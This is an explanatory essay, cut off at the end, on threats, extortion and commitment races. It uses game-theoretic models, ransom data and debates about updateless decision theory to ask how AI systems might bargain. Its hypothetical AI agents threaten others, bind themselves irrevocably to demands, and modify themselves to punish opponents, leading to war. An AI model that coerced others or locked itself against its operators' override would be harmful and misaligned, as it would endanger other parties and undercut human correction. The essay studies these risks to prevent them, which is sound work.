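A target usually doesn't know which kind of threatener it will meet. Let f be the share of threateners who are unresponsive, meaning that they make the threat whatever the target's policy is and carry it out if refused. Suppose the rest threaten only targets who would concede. A target known to concede is then always threatened and loses 4, while one known to refuse is threatened only by the unresponsive share and loses 9f on average. Refusing is therefore better if f is below 4/9. If one threatener in ten is unresponsive, the refuser loses 0.9 on average instead of 4, but if six in ten are, it loses 5.4 and would do better to concede. If a threat that is carried out has only a 50% chance of causing damage, the refuser loses 4.5f on average, and refusing is better as long as f is below about 89%.

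The share f also depends on what targets do. A threatener that binds itself before learning about its target profits only if more than one target in five concedes. If nearly all targets refuse, binding early loses money, and threateners have reason to stop. If most concede, more threateners will bind themselves early, and once f is above 4/9, each target does better by conceding. Either situation can sustain itself, so a population of agents could settle into frequent threats even though all targets would be better off if they all refused.

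Reputation is another reason to refuse. *Factors of extortion scenarios* argues that the strongest effect of giving in is to encourage others to extort the same target. In the running example, a target facing a threatener that is already committed to carrying out its threat is 5 better off if it concedes. But if conceding brings two more threats, each of which leaves the target 4 worse off, it loses 3 overall. Carrying out a threat can also make a threatener's future threats more credible, although according to the paper, the effects on its reputation will probably be bad for it in most cases.

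### Is it rational to refuse once the threat has arrived?

A target could use a contract or a piece of code to bind itself to refuse extortion. According to functional decision theory, a rational agent would refuse even without binding itself. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two AI safety researchers, set out the theory in a 2017 paper. Under this theory, an agent asks which output of its decision procedure would have the best results, counting the effects on anyone who has predicted what that procedure will do.

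In one of their cases, a blackmailer has a program that will publish a secret, costing each side $1,000,000, unless the victim pays $1,000. She can't stop the program once it is running. She predicts the victim's behaviour perfectly and starts the program only if she predicts that the victim will pay. Under causal decision theory, which compares the effects of the available acts from now on, a victim who receives the demand should pay, since $1,000 is less than $1,000,000. Under functional decision theory, the victim should refuse, and because the blackmailer foresees this, a victim who follows the theory never receives a demand.

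The result depends heavily on how accurately the blackmailer predicts. Suppose she is wrong 1% of the time, whether the victim would pay or refuse. Someone who always refuses then receives a demand 1% of the time and loses $10,000 on average, while someone who always pays loses $990 on average. Refusing is the better policy only if she is wrong less than about 0.1% of the time, so functional decision theory would recommend paying this blackmailer.

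The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz objects to the theory even when the prediction is perfect. He accepts that it is useful to be known as someone who refuses, but argues that a person who has already received the demand can no longer avoid being blackmailed, and that refusing only makes things worse. William MacAskill, another philosopher, argues that a predictor may go by something that merely correlates with the agent's choice, such as where the agent comes from, instead of modelling the agent's reasoning. A blackmailer who predicts this way would send the same demands whatever the victim's decision procedure was, so refusing would not prevent them.

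Derek Parfit had described much the same problem in 1984. He imagines two people on an island, one of whom forces the other to work by threatening to blow them both up. The victim can end this by becoming someone who always ignores threats and letting the threatener see it. But the threatener then forgets about this change, demands a coconut and repeats the threat. The victim refuses, and both die. Parfit concludes that the refusal was irrational, even though it was rational to become someone who would refuse.

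Defenders of functional decision theory judge the policy, while Parfit and Schwarz judge the act. Both sides can agree that a designer, who chooses an AI system's dispositions before any threat arrives, should make it refuse if enough threateners will notice and respond. They disagree about a system that can still reconsider when the threat comes. If it reasons as Parfit does, it will concede unless something prevents it, and a threatener that knows this will not be deterred. Updateless agents, which follow the policy that looked best before they received their information, avoid this problem but have others in a commitment race.

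### Refusing some of the time

An agent that flatly refuses can lose a lot if the other side has made an honest mistake or is too committed to change course. Yudkowsky has proposed a graded version of refusal, which he explains with the ultimatum game. Suppose the players are dividing 10 and the responder considers 5 each to be fair. If the proposer offers 4 and keeps 6, the responder accepts with a probability slightly below 5/6. The proposer then expects slightly less than 6 × 5/6 = 5, so it would have done better to offer an even split.

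| Offer | Proposer keeps if accepted | Responder accepts with probability just under | Proposer expects just under | Responder expects about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 5/6 | 5 | 3.33 |
| 3 | 7 | 5/7 | 5 | 2.14 |
| 2 | 8 | 5/8 | 5 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 9 | 5/9 | 5 | 0.56 |

A responder that rejected every offer below 5 would also remove the incentive to make low offers, but it would get nothing whenever it received one, while the graded responder still makes a deal most of the time. In Yudkowsky's version, the acceptance probabilities fall slightly faster than those in the table, so the proposer does a little worse with each step away from the fair split.

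The proposal grew out of Yudkowsky's earlier principle that an agent may accept a bargain it considers unfair as long as the other side also does worse than it would have under a fair one. *Cooperative Oracles* formalises this principle by giving each player a "fair set" of outcomes in which it does not feel exploited.

Samin's *how to give in to threats without incentivizing them* extends the graded method to threats and to Chicken. In Symmetric Chicken, a fair deal gives each player 3. If Player 1 commits to Dare, its average payoff falls below 3 once Player 2 Dares more than one time in seven. Player 2 can therefore swerve about 85% of the time and still leave Player 1 worse off than under the fair deal.

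The method reduces the target's losses more when a failed threat hurts the threatener more. In the running example, the threatener loses only 1 when the target refuses, so the target can concede at most one time in five without making the threat profitable. Against an unresponsive threatener, the target then loses about 8 on average, compared with 9 if it always refuses. If the threatener lost 16 instead of 1, the target could concede almost four times in five, and its average loss would be close to 5.

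To set the probabilities, the target has to know roughly what the threatener stands to gain and lose. Samin recommends that a target with no such knowledge refuse outright. The threatener also has to believe that the target will really randomise, since a target that has drawn "refuse" will be tempted to draw again. Code that others can inspect would help convince the threatener.

The method also relies on the proposer caring about the response. Critics have imagined proposers that would offer the same 4 regardless, which Samin calls "stones". His post recommends treating them like any other threatener, because a target that makes exceptions for stones will attract more of them. In the comments he accepts that agents following functional decision theory would give in to stones if doing so had no effect on how many came. A more serious problem is that if both sides use graded refusal but have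 different ideas of what is fair, each will reject some of the other's sincere offers.

### Threats, offers and hard bargains

A policy of refusing threats is useful only if the agent can recognise them. A bank that says it will repossess a house unless the owner pays the mortgage is demanding something and announcing a harm, as a threatener does. But repossession is in the bank's interest once the owner stops paying, so a commitment to refuse would only lose the owner the house. Parfit calls such a statement a warning, and reserves "threat" for cases in which carrying it out would be worse for both sides. One way to tell warnings from threats is to ask whether the other party would still carry out the harm if it were certain that the target would never comply. The bank would still repossess the house, while the threatener in the running example would have no reason to act.

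"Worse" needs a baseline, and in a hard bargain the choice of baseline can decide whether a demand counts as a threat. Suppose a seller says she will walk away unless the buyer pays $16,000, and by doing so may give up a sale at a lower price that would benefit both. Walking away leaves them both worse off than that sale would, so it looks like a threat. But neither is worse off than if they had never met, and by that baseline her price is an offer.

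The repeated prisoner's dilemma has the same ambiguity, because the same strategies and payoffs can be described differently depending on the baseline. If the baseline is mutual defection, an extorter with a factor of 3 offers its opponent a chance to improve its payoff from 1 to 1.91. If the baseline is mutual cooperation, the extorter uses the prospect of defection to push its opponent's payoff down from 3 to 1.91.

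Philosophers have tried to say which baseline is right. In his 1969 essay "Coercion", Robert Nozick considered both what would normally happen and what morality requires. These lead to different answers in his example of a slave owner who beats a slave every day and then proposes to skip a beating if the slave does something for him. The proposal is an offer compared with what normally happens, but a threat compared with how the owner ought to behave.

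A baseline of what normally happens is easy to manipulate, because a threatener can start doing harm and then offer to stop in exchange for concessions. A moral baseline avoids this but requires the parties to agree about what they owe each other. A baseline of no interaction is clearer, but two AI systems that share a power grid or a market have no obvious state in which they do not interact.

An agent that treats every hard bargain as a threat will lose many worthwhile deals, while one that treats threats as hard bargains will give in and attract more threats. *Factors of extortion scenarios* suggests distinguishing the two by their incentives, since giving in to extortion rewards people for being able to harm the target, whereas a successful bargain does not. By that standard, the seller of the house is not an extorter even if her price is outrageous.

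In a repeated game, an agent may be able to recognise extortion from the history of play, without access to the other player's strategy. *Recognising and evaluating the effectiveness of extortion in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* describes a method for doing this. Applied to 204 strategies, the method identified known extorters and also others that did not fit Press and Dyson's exact definition. But it needs a long history, which agents that meet only once don't have. It also takes mutual defection as the baseline, so it measures how unequally the players share the surplus but not whether either is entitled to more.

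### Evidence from kidnapping and ransomware

Governments have tried committing to refuse, mostly by declaring that they will not pay ransoms or by forbidding others to pay. Unlike in the running example, a kidnapper or ransomware group has already done some of the harm by the time it makes its demand, and a group that has encrypted a victim's files loses nothing by withholding the key. The commitment therefore has to deter the attack itself, by making attackers expect no profit from it.

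Studies disagree about whether making concessions to kidnappers leads to more kidnappings. Patrick Brandt, Justin George and Todd Sandler (2016) compared groups of countries that differed in how often they made concessions to terrorist kidnappers. They estimated that the kidnappers' successes in negotiation led to 64% to 87% more kidnappings during 2001–2013. Christopher Mellon, Peter Bergen and David Sterman (2017), writing for the think tank New America, found no clear link between a Western country's policy on ransoms and how many of its citizens were taken. They did find that jihadist groups freed 81% of their hostages from European Union countries, some of whose governments pay, but only 25% of those from the United States, which officially refuses.

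Both findings could be true. Paying may encourage kidnapping in general, while one country's refusal does little to protect its own citizens. Kidnappers often take whoever is within reach and learn the person's nationality later. They may also doubt that a government will keep to its policy, or expect the family to pay instead. In the terms used above, the refusal is hard to observe and not very credible, and the hostages are the ones who suffer when the government carries it out.

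Italy tried to make refusal more credible in 1991 with a law that froze the assets of kidnapped people's families. Kidnappings for ransom fell afterwards, but they had already been falling since their peak in the late 1970s, so it is hard to say how much the law contributed. Such a law also gives families a reason not to report a kidnapping to the police.

Ransomware victims have become much less willing to pay. Coveware, which negotiates for victims, reported that 85% of its clients paid in early 2019 and about 25% in late 2024. Chainalysis, which traces cryptocurrency, estimated that total payments fell from $1.25 billion in 2023 to about $814 million in 2024. Yet ransomware groups listed more victims on their websites in 2024 than in any earlier year. Low costs may explain this. If an attack costs a group $10,000 and a successful one brings in $500,000, the group breaks even when 2% of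 victims pay. If three in four victims refused, the group would earn less but would still profit from continuing.

Bans on ransom payments have covered only some victims. North Carolina banned public bodies from paying in 2021 and Florida did the same in 2022, and attacks on public bodies in both states have continued. In July 2025 the British government announced that it would ban payments by public bodies and operators of critical infrastructure, and would require other organisations to notify the authorities before they pay. A partial ban may redirect attacks towards private firms that can still pay. Its effect on public bodies depends on whether attackers choose their victims individually. A group that sends the same malicious email to thousands of organisations doesn't check which of them may legally pay. It is close to an unresponsive threatener, and a commitment to refuse gives no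 protection against a threatener of that type.

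## Commitment races: how both sides can commit too early

A threatener and its target both lose if one commits to carrying out the threat and the other commits to refusing before either sees the other's commitment. Ordinary bargaining can go wrong in the same way. In *The Commitment Races problem*, the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo (2019) argued that AI systems could end up in this position because each would want to commit as soon as possible, and that the results could be disastrous for all of them.

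### Why an agent would commit while it knows little

The argument concerns agents that choose actions entirely by their expected consequences. Such an agent doesn't care how its situation came about, so it yields whenever yielding is its best option, even if someone maliciously arranged for that to be the case. Kokotajlo calls these agents "cowards" for this reason, and "bullies" because they will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in and unlikely to retaliate.

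When two such agents meet, the one that commits first can largely control what the other does. Each therefore wants to commit before it learns of the other's commitment, because it will yield once it knows. Each also has a reason to wait, because it could choose a better commitment after learning more about the other agent and thinking longer about bargaining. Kokotajlo claims that the wish to be first makes an agent commit earlier than would otherwise be best. The agent then commits while it still knows little, and may overlook dangers that it would have noticed later.

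Kokotajlo compares this to the centipede game, in which two players take turns choosing whether to take the larger part of a growing pot or pass. Both do well if they keep passing, but each would like to take the larger part just before the other does. In a commitment race, the agents would all benefit from learning more before anyone commits, but each benefits from committing a little sooner than the rest.

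"First" here refers to the order in which agents learn about each other. Suppose one system commits to a demand in January, and another that has never heard of it commits to a demand in June. Neither yields, because neither knew of the other's commitment when it made its own, just as if they had committed at the same moment. But if the January system had predicted the June demand before choosing its own, it would have adapted to that demand, and the June system would have won the race despite committing later.

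An agent that studies its rivals can end up yielding to commitments that a less curious agent would never have discovered. Thinking can have the same effect if an agent can work out by reasoning alone what others will commit to. Kokotajlo thinks that agents whose reasoning others can predict are under constant pressure to commit before thinking for long. He regards becoming an updateless agent as making many commitments at once.

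The post makes these claims tentatively. It says disastrous commitments are not necessarily the default outcome, but that the stakes justify much more work on preventing them.

### A race in Symmetric Chicken

A small model shows how much damage a commitment race can do when both players understand it perfectly. Before the cars set off, each driver decides whether to remove its steering wheel, which would commit it to Dare, without seeing what the other has decided. If only one driver commits, the other notices in time and swerves. If neither commits, they play the mixed equilibrium, which gives each an expected payoff of 8/3.

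| | Player 2: Commit | Player 2: Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1: Commit | −9, −9 | 5, 1 |
| Player 1: Wait | 1, 5 | 8/3, 8/3 |

There are two equilibria in which one driver commits and the other waits, but nothing in the game determines which driver gets which role. In the symmetric equilibrium, both commit with the same probability c. A driver then expects:

- from committing, −9c + 5(1 − c) = 5 − 14c
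- from waiting, 1c + (8/3)(1 − c) = 8/3 − 5c/3

The two payoffs are equal when 37c/3 = 7/3, so c = 7/37, or about 19%. Each driver's expected payoff is 5 − 14 × 7/37 = 87/37, or about 2.35, compared with 2.67 if neither could commit. Both drivers commit about 3.6% of the time. Another 1.8% of the time, neither commits but they crash anyway, so the collision rate rises from 2.8% to about 5.4%. Both drivers would be better off if neither could remove its steering wheel, but neither gains by keeping its own wheel on.

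Suppose instead that two drivers who wait can rely on each other to Swerve, so waiting together is worth 3. The table is then the original game's, with Commit in place of Dare. In the equilibrium where each driver commits one time in six, each expects 8/3, so the chance to commit early cancels the whole benefit of being able to agree.

The losses grow if the drivers have several opportunities to commit. After each round, they see whether anyone has committed, and they move to the next round only if nobody has. The payoffs in each round are then those in the table above, except that the expected payoff from the next round replaces 8/3.

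| Rounds in which the drivers can commit | Expected payoff of each | Chance of a collision |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.67 | 2.8% |
| 1 | 2.35 | 5.4% |
| 2 | 2.07 | 7.8% |
| 5 | 1.47 | 12.8% |
| 10 | 1.10 | 15.9% |
| Unlimited number (limit) | 1.00 | 16.7% |

With enough rounds, each driver expects no more than it would get by always yielding. Waiting is worth less in the early rounds because the other driver will have many more chances to commit, which makes committing immediately more attractive.

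The race does less harm when a collision would be worse, because drivers commit less often. If a crash lowered each driver's payoff by 99 instead of 9, then with a single round each would commit only about 2% of the time, and they would collide in fewer than one game in a thousand. The race would lower each driver's expected payoff by only about 0.04. This is some reason to doubt that agents would rush into a catastrophic war.

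But the calculation assumes that each driver knows how likely the other is to commit. In the original table, committing is better whenever that likelihood is below 19%. If both drivers estimate it at 10%, both commit and crash. An agent that commits before learning about the other is especially likely to underestimate the likelihood that the other will commit.

### Two demands for 60%

The Center on Long-Term Risk's 60% case, in which two AI systems can each lock in a demand before verifying the other's, has a similar structure. Suppose that a system that waits takes 40% if it finds the other locked in, and that two systems that wait split the resource evenly. If p is the probability that the other system has locked in, locking in yields an average of 60(1 − p) percent of the resource, and waiting yields 40p + 50(1 − p) percent. Locking in is better if p is below 1/5. In the symmetric equilibrium,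 each system locks in one time in five, both do so 4% of the time, and each gets 48% on average instead of the 50% it would get if both waited.

Faster verification helps only if the two systems would commit at different times. Suppose each becomes able to lock in its demand at a random moment during a ten-day period, and does so at once unless it has already verified the other's demand. If verification takes a day, both lock in their demands, and so clash, 19% of the time. Cutting verification to an hour reduces this to less than 1%. But each system has a reason to get ready before the other, so they may become ready at nearly the same time. If they become ready less than an hour apart, they will still clash when verification takes an hour.

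### Conflict between agents that want only a fair share

Two sides can make incompatible commitments even if neither is greedy. In Kokotajlo's example, two AI systems think briefly about commitment races and then modify themselves to resist and heavily punish anyone who bullies them. One regards a demand for more than the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, while the other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution as its standard. They meet many years later and end up in an all-out war.

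The Nash solution maximises the product of the two sides' gains, while the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained. If two players are dividing a pie and each values it in proportion to its share, both solutions split it evenly. The solutions can differ if one player values extra pie less and less as its share grows.

Suppose the first agent's payoff u₁ is the square root of its share, the second agent's payoff u₂ is its share, and both get 0 if they fight. The best available combinations of payoffs then lie on the curve u₂ = 1 − u₁².

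- Under the Nash solution, the product u₁(1 − u₁²) is largest when 3u₁² = 1. The first agent's payoff is 0.577 and the second's is 0.667.
- Under the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, the payoffs must be equal, because each agent could get at most 1. Solving u = 1 − u² gives 0.618 for both.

Suppose the first agent commits to fight unless it gets its Kalai-Smorodinsky payoff, which requires 38.2% of the pie, and the second commits to fight unless it gets its Nash payoff, which requires 66.7%. These shares add up to 104.9%, so the agents go to war. Either could prevent this by lowering its required payoff by about 7%.

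If the agents swapped standards, the first would require 0.577 and the second 0.618, and some of the pie would be left over. They clash because each holds the standard that favours it. An agent that chooses among respectable principles of fairness before it knows whom it will face may well pick one that suits its own situation. Other principles are possible too, and if the first agent considered equal shares fair, it would want 50% and the total would come to 116.7%.

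### When economists predict incompatible commitments

The idea that both sides might commit to too much predates the discussion of AI. Crawford (1982), in *A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining*, first formalized Schelling's account of commitment. In the model, two bargainers announce demands simultaneously. If the demands are incompatible, each privately learns what penalty it would face for backing down, then decides whether to do so. A bargainer may therefore make a high demand, hoping that it will be unable to back down while the other side still can.

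*Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment* (Dutta 2011) reconstructs Crawford's result in a slightly simpler model. Backing down is free with probability 1 − q and costs more than the whole pie with probability q. If both players back down, each gets what the other offered plus half of what remains. There is always an equilibrium in which each player demands a share of (1 + q)/2, backs down if doing so is free, and otherwise holds out.

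With q = 0.2, each player demands exactly 60%. A player that can back down for free gets 0.8 × 60 = 48% on average by holding out. Conceding also averages 48%, since it yields 40% against an opponent that holds out and 50% against one that also concedes, so the player gains nothing by holding out. Demanding only 40% at the start would rule out a conflict, but the player would do worse.

| Chance that a player cannot back down | Each demands | Chance of conflict | Each gets on average |
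|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 60% | 4% | 48% |
| 50% | 75% | 25% | 37.5% |
| 90% | 95% | 81% | 9.5% |

In the last row, conflict is likely, yet neither player can do better by lowering its demand. A 10% chance of getting 95% is worth more than the 5% the other side is offering.

When q is below one half, every equilibrium of the model carries some risk of conflict. Dutta explains that a player who raises its demand from a compatible position gets what it demands if its own commitment holds and its opponent's fails, which happens with probability q(1 − q). It loses everything if both commitments hold, which happens with probability q². With q = 0.2, these probabilities are 16% and 4%. Unreliable commitments make aggressive demands tempting because the other side's commitment will probably fail.

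*Commitment and Conflict in Bilateral Bargaining* (Ellingsen and Miettinen, 2008) reached a stronger conclusion by adding a small cost of attempting a commitment. *Commitment, Conflict, and Status Quo in Bargaining* (Pei, 2025) sets out the core of the argument. Suppose that two players split the pie evenly if both stay flexible, and that commitments never fail. Committing to 50% or less is pointless, because a player who stays flexible does at least as well and avoids the cost. Each player can therefore expect that if the other commits, it will be to more than half.

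Committing to 60% is worse than a gamble that commits to the whole pie 60% of the time and stays flexible otherwise, whether the opponent is flexible or committed. Against a flexible opponent, the gamble yields 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 50 = 80% of the pie on average, instead of 60%. Against a committed opponent, a demand for 60% yields nothing, while the gamble yields no less and incurs the cost less often. The same reasoning eliminates every demand below the whole pie.

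Only two choices are left, demanding everything and staying flexible. In two of the three equilibria, one player demands everything and the other stays flexible. In the third, both players randomise between the two choices. If committing to demand everything lowers a player's payoff by 1% of the pie, then in this third equilibrium each player commits 98% of the time, they end in conflict about 96% of the time, and each has an expected payoff of only 1% of the pie.

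If commitments sometimes fail, the two peaceful outcomes disappear as well. Ellingsen and Miettinen assume that each attempt succeeds with a fixed probability q below 1. If the cost of an attempt is small enough, both players try to commit to demanding the entire pie, and conflict follows with probability q². Suppose q = 0.9 and a player expects the other to demand everything. If it stays flexible, it gets half the pie when the other's commitment fails, which averages 5% of the pie. If it attempts the same commitment, it averages 9.5% before costs, so it should try if an attempt costs less than 4.5% of the pie. If the other's commitment were certain to hold, a second attempt would gain nothing, and the player would yield to save the cost.

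Slightly unreliable commitments can therefore be more dangerous than perfect ones. If an AI system's operators might override its commitment, or its code might contain an exploitable loophole, opponents could gamble on such a failure. *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining* also stresses the importance of timing, noting that Ellingsen and Miettinen's result assumes the parties can attempt commitments only before negotiations begin.

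In *Tough negotiations*, Ellingsen and Miettinen (2014) relaxed this assumption by letting commitments wear off at random and letting uncommitted negotiators make new ones. The only equilibrium of the type they study is a war of attrition, in which agreement comes late. Two successors that can never revise their incompatible demands would not reach even a late agreement.

### Would capable agents really race?

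One objection is that people rarely ruin each other with rash commitments, and recent experimental evidence supports it. Chlaß and Miettinen (2025), in *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, had pairs of people divide 12 euros. One person proposed a division and the other could reject it, in which case the proposer got 2 euros and the responder got nothing. In some versions, the responder alone or both players could first commit irrevocably to a minimum share. A selfish responder should have demanded 10 euros. Responders instead asked for about half, and even closer to half when both players could commit. In later rounds of the versions with commitment, players lost almost no money to disagreement, while responders in the version without it still often rejected proposals.

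The results are consistent with people returning fair treatment and caring about equal opportunities, but an agent that cares only about consequences for its own goals would have neither motive. The game is also a mild test of a commitment race, because the proposer gets whatever the responder leaves and gains nothing by committing. In an experiment by Chen and colleagues that Chlaß and Miettinen describe, responders committed just as aggressively whether or not they could see the proposer's commitment first, so they apparently paid little attention to the risk of a clash.

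Kokotajlo replies that AI systems may be able to make firmer and more credible commitments than people, and that some of these systems may be hard to retaliate against. Besides, costly fights do happen among people, particularly where no authority can stop them.

Wars are the clearest case, although they support the argument less directly than they seem to. States sometimes fight even though a settlement would spare both sides the costs, and Powell's *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict* divides the usual explanations into informational problems and commitment problems. In this literature, a commitment problem usually means that a state cannot bind itself to keep a promise, for instance after it has grown stronger. AI systems with better means of commitment might avoid some of those wars while becoming more exposed to commitment races.

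Reputation is another restraint. Kokotajlo accepts that it usually prevents bullying but argues that it may fail when one encounter matters more than all later ones, or when a system doubts it will ever meet other powerful agents who know its history.

Reputation can also encourage early commitment. In Pei's model of repeated bargaining, the last division the players reached becomes the default for the next round, so a player who accepts a bad deal once will face it again. This makes both sides readier to risk a breakdown. But a player can also protect a good precedent by committing to half the pie. Pei shows that if the players are patient and the direct loss from making a commitment is small, there are equilibria in which both commit to half in almost every period, though they still have to coordinate on such an equilibrium.

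Some critics doubt that an agent clever enough to be dangerous would fall for an argument that it must commit at once. They say an agent that did would also fall for many similar silly arguments. Kokotajlo replies that it would be good if the critics were right, but that nobody should count on it.

A better answer to the objection is that neither driver makes a mistake in the symmetric equilibrium of the Chicken race above, since committing 19% of the time is a best response to an opponent that does the same. Greater intelligence alone would not help either driver, but it would help if it let the two agree on another way to settle the matter before either committed. The objection does apply to agents that commit without considering that others may be doing the same, because a driver that expects its opponent to commit more than 19% of the time should wait.

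### When no race arises

A commitment race occurs only if being the only one to commit is better than waiting along with everyone else. In Chicken the difference is 5 − 8/3 = 7/3, so neither driver would remove its steering wheel if the removal itself reduced its payoff by more than that. Matching pennies produces no race because a player who reveals its choice early loses. Two parties also avoid a clash if one can verify the other's commitment before making its own, even if the resulting division is very unequal.

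Commitments that are certain, free and permanent need not cause trouble either. Chlaß and Miettinen cite proofs that such commitments leave every equilibrium of the original game available. If two players both expect an even split, each can commit to exactly half, and neither gains by asking for more. The danger comes from uncertainty about what the other side will commit to or whether its commitment will hold.

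Knowing the penalty for backing down in advance can remove some of this uncertainty. Dutta's *Essays on the Impact of Commitment on Bargaining and Efficiency* (2012) analyses a game in which both players know these penalties, which rise with the size of the concession. In every equilibrium without randomisation, the players' demands add up to exactly the whole pie. If a player loses one further point for each point it concedes, each player's share lies between one-third and two-thirds. If it loses nine further points, the range narrows to between 47% and 53%. When a player asks for too much, its opponent would gain so little by conceding that the opponent can credibly hold out.

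The same effect can prevent conflict even if the players don't know the costs of backing down when they make their demands. In Dutta's 2011 paper, the risk of conflict persists if backing down is either free or prohibitively expensive. The risk disappears if the cost can take any value in between and is the same for both players, as long as they choose definite demands and then observe the cost with a little noise. With separate costs, conflict also disappears if the costs tend to be high, so that, for example, the chance of a cost below 30% of the pie is at most 30%. Ellingsen and Miettinen's model leaves out this penalty for greed because it fixes the probability that a commitment succeeds. For AI systems, much therefore depends on whether a commitment can give way under pressure or is all-or-nothing. Code that never reconsiders a demand is closer to the second kind.

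Delay also depends on how many parties there are and whether all of them must agree. In *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining*, Miettinen and Vanberg (2023) study groups of three or more whose members can commit to rejecting any proposal that gives them less than a chosen amount. These commitments last for one round and sometimes fail. If everyone must agree, there is always an equilibrium with wasteful delays, and the delays get worse as the group grows. If the group can decide without the agreement of every member, no equilibrium of the kind they study has any delay. A member who commits to demanding a large share risks being left out of the deal, so the members compete to be included. Two AI systems that can deal only with each other cannot leave either one out, since any agreement between them has to be unanimous.

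## Whether updateless reasoning avoids the race

Kokotajlo's argument is about agents that yield to a commitment whenever yielding is their best option. If others could predict that an agent would not yield to commitments made to exploit it, they would have no reason to make them. Updateless agents, which keep to the policy that looked best at the start, seem able to refuse. Some writers therefore expect capable AI systems to avoid commitment races altogether.

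### Choosing a policy in advance

In *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, Soto (2024) explains updateless choice with a bet called counterfactual mugging. Someone tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, they ask the agent for $100. If it lands tails, they give the agent $1,000, but only if they predict that the agent would have paid after heads.

An agent that decides after seeing heads gains nothing by paying. But before the toss, a policy of paying is worth half of $1,000 minus half of $100, or $450, while a policy of refusing is worth nothing. Under causal decision theory, an agent would want to commit before the toss to paying, but would refuse if it saw heads without having committed. An updateless agent pays whether or not it has committed. With these amounts, paying is the better policy if the prediction is right more than 55% of the time.

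The same reasoning can protect a driver in Symmetric Chicken. Suppose Player 1 can predict Player 2's policy and removes its own steering wheel only if Player 2 would then swerve. If Player 2's policy is to swerve, Player 2 gets 1. If its policy is to Dare anyway, Player 1 leaves the wheel on and they play the mixed equilibrium, which is worth 8/3 to each. An updateless Player 2 therefore chooses the policy of Daring against a driver with no wheel, and never has to carry it out because Player 1 keeps its wheel.

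This result depends on what Player 2 believed at the start. Let f be the probability Player 2 initially assigned to the other driver removing its wheel regardless of Player 2's policy. Daring against a committed driver is then worth −9f + (8/3)(1 − f) on average, which is more than 1 only if f is below 1/7. Kokotajlo similarly argues in the comments under his post that an updateless agent will yield if it starts out believing that others have already committed, and will make demands if it starts out expecting others to yield.

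### Yudkowsky's case against the race

In the same comments, Yudkowsky argued that commitment races happen only between agents who, in some sense, "act like idiots" when an opponent appears committed. If an opponent demanded $6 out of $10, he would use the graded refusal described earlier, so the opponent would do no better than if it had asked for $5. Committing earlier wouldn't help, because Yudkowsky's response depends on the size of the demand, not on when the opponent committed to it. A capable opponent would predict this and ask for $5.

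Yudkowsky also rejects the idea that whichever agent commits first in the order of reasoning gets $9 and the other has to accept $1. He is especially suspicious of arguments that the less intelligent agent would win, as might happen if thinking less made it easier to commit early. He developed timeless decision theory, a forerunner of functional decision theory, because he doubted that two perfectly rational agents who knew all about each other would have to defect in the prisoner's dilemma. He recommends the same doubt about commitment races.

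Wei Dai, who first proposed updateless decision theory, was less sure that a good solution exists. He had thought about the problem on and off since 2009 without much progress, and did not know how to turn Yudkowsky's reasoning into a decision theory, even an informal one. He found it plausible that agents would simply try to win the race as cleverly as they could, perhaps with some trade and cooperation. Yudkowsky agreed that there was a basic structural problem he couldn't resolve. He said he had described properties that a solution should have, not a way to derive one.

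### Kokotajlo's doubts about simple algorithms

Kokotajlo accepted that agents that deserve to be called rational would probably handle these cases well, but he was less confident about the AI systems people will build. Under standard accounts of rationality, an agent chooses its best response, so a system built on those accounts would yield to a committed opponent. A system could also learn this reasoning early in its development and already be in a race by the time it could change itself.

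He also doubts that any simple decision algorithm does well among many different agents that interact for a long time, learn about one another and modify themselves. He suggests that even the best such algorithm might do worse than 90% of humans. He would therefore consider messier methods, such as imitating an idealised wise person with good tools.

He also suggests giving an ordinary maximiser an extra rule against being exploited. The system would check each plan with a classifier trained to recognise exploitation. An opponent might find a form of exploitation that the classifier missed, and an overcautious classifier would reject good deals. Even a perfect classifier would not protect the system from an opponent that had committed to harming anyone who refused its demands. That opponent would harm the system without gaining anything from the refusal, so the harm would not be exploitation.

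Kokotajlo is nevertheless fairly optimistic. If most agents resist bullying, an agent that commits to aggressive demands will mostly get into fights. Humans have also developed norms of fairness that AI systems could learn from. Dai replied that people often give in to threats, and that AI systems that learn from people or defer to them may do no better. Kokotajlo agreed about systems that defer, but thought systems that learn from people could surpass them. He added that human societies mostly function despite these failings.

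### Deciding how long to think

An agent with unlimited logical knowledge would know everything that follows from its beliefs. Real agents have to work out the consequences, which takes time. For example, the trillionth digit of pi is already fixed, but an agent that hasn't calculated it may as well treat it as equally likely to be odd or even.

Soto's bet can use this digit instead of a coin. An agent that calculates the digit and decides whether to pay based on the result will refuse when it would have to pay. If others can predict this, it also loses the $1,000 in the other case. It therefore has a reason not to let this decision depend on the digit, even though knowing the digit might be useful for something else.

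Another agent's policy, like the digit of pi, can be something an agent works out by reasoning alone. If one AI system has a copy of another's code, it may be able to work out what the other will demand before they exchange any messages. Even without the code, thinking about the other's incentives is a rough way of simulating it. *Evaluating Prediction in Acausal Mixed-Motive Settings* (Chan, 2025) calls interactions acausal if the agents influence each other without communicating or having any other causal effect on each other.

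An agent therefore has to decide how long to think before it fixes its policy. It may overlook something important if it stops early, but if it keeps thinking, it may discover that another agent has committed to a high demand, and yield to it.

### How the race moves into the prior

Yudkowsky replied to Soto that an updateless agent should never need to remain ignorant. It responds to new information as its past self would have wanted, so learning something should not harm it. An opponent could still punish it for learning, but the opponent would lose by doing so.

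Soto agreed that the agent can learn whatever it likes, but it must decide in advance which of its later actions may depend on what it learns. If its demand can depend on its opponent's, it avoids clashes but becomes easier to manipulate. The right choice depends on its prior, which is its beliefs before it learns anything about its opponent.

In a version of the pie game with demands of 60% and 40%, the choice of policy depends heavily on the agent's prior. The agent can adapt, asking for 40% if the other side demands 60% and for 60% otherwise, or it can demand 60% regardless. Suppose it believes that, with probability r, its opponent will predict its policy and choose the best response, and that otherwise the opponent has already fixed a demand of 60%.

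- Adapting yields 40% in both cases, because an opponent that predicts this policy demands 60%.
- Always demanding 60% yields 60% with probability r and nothing otherwise, for an average of 60r percent.

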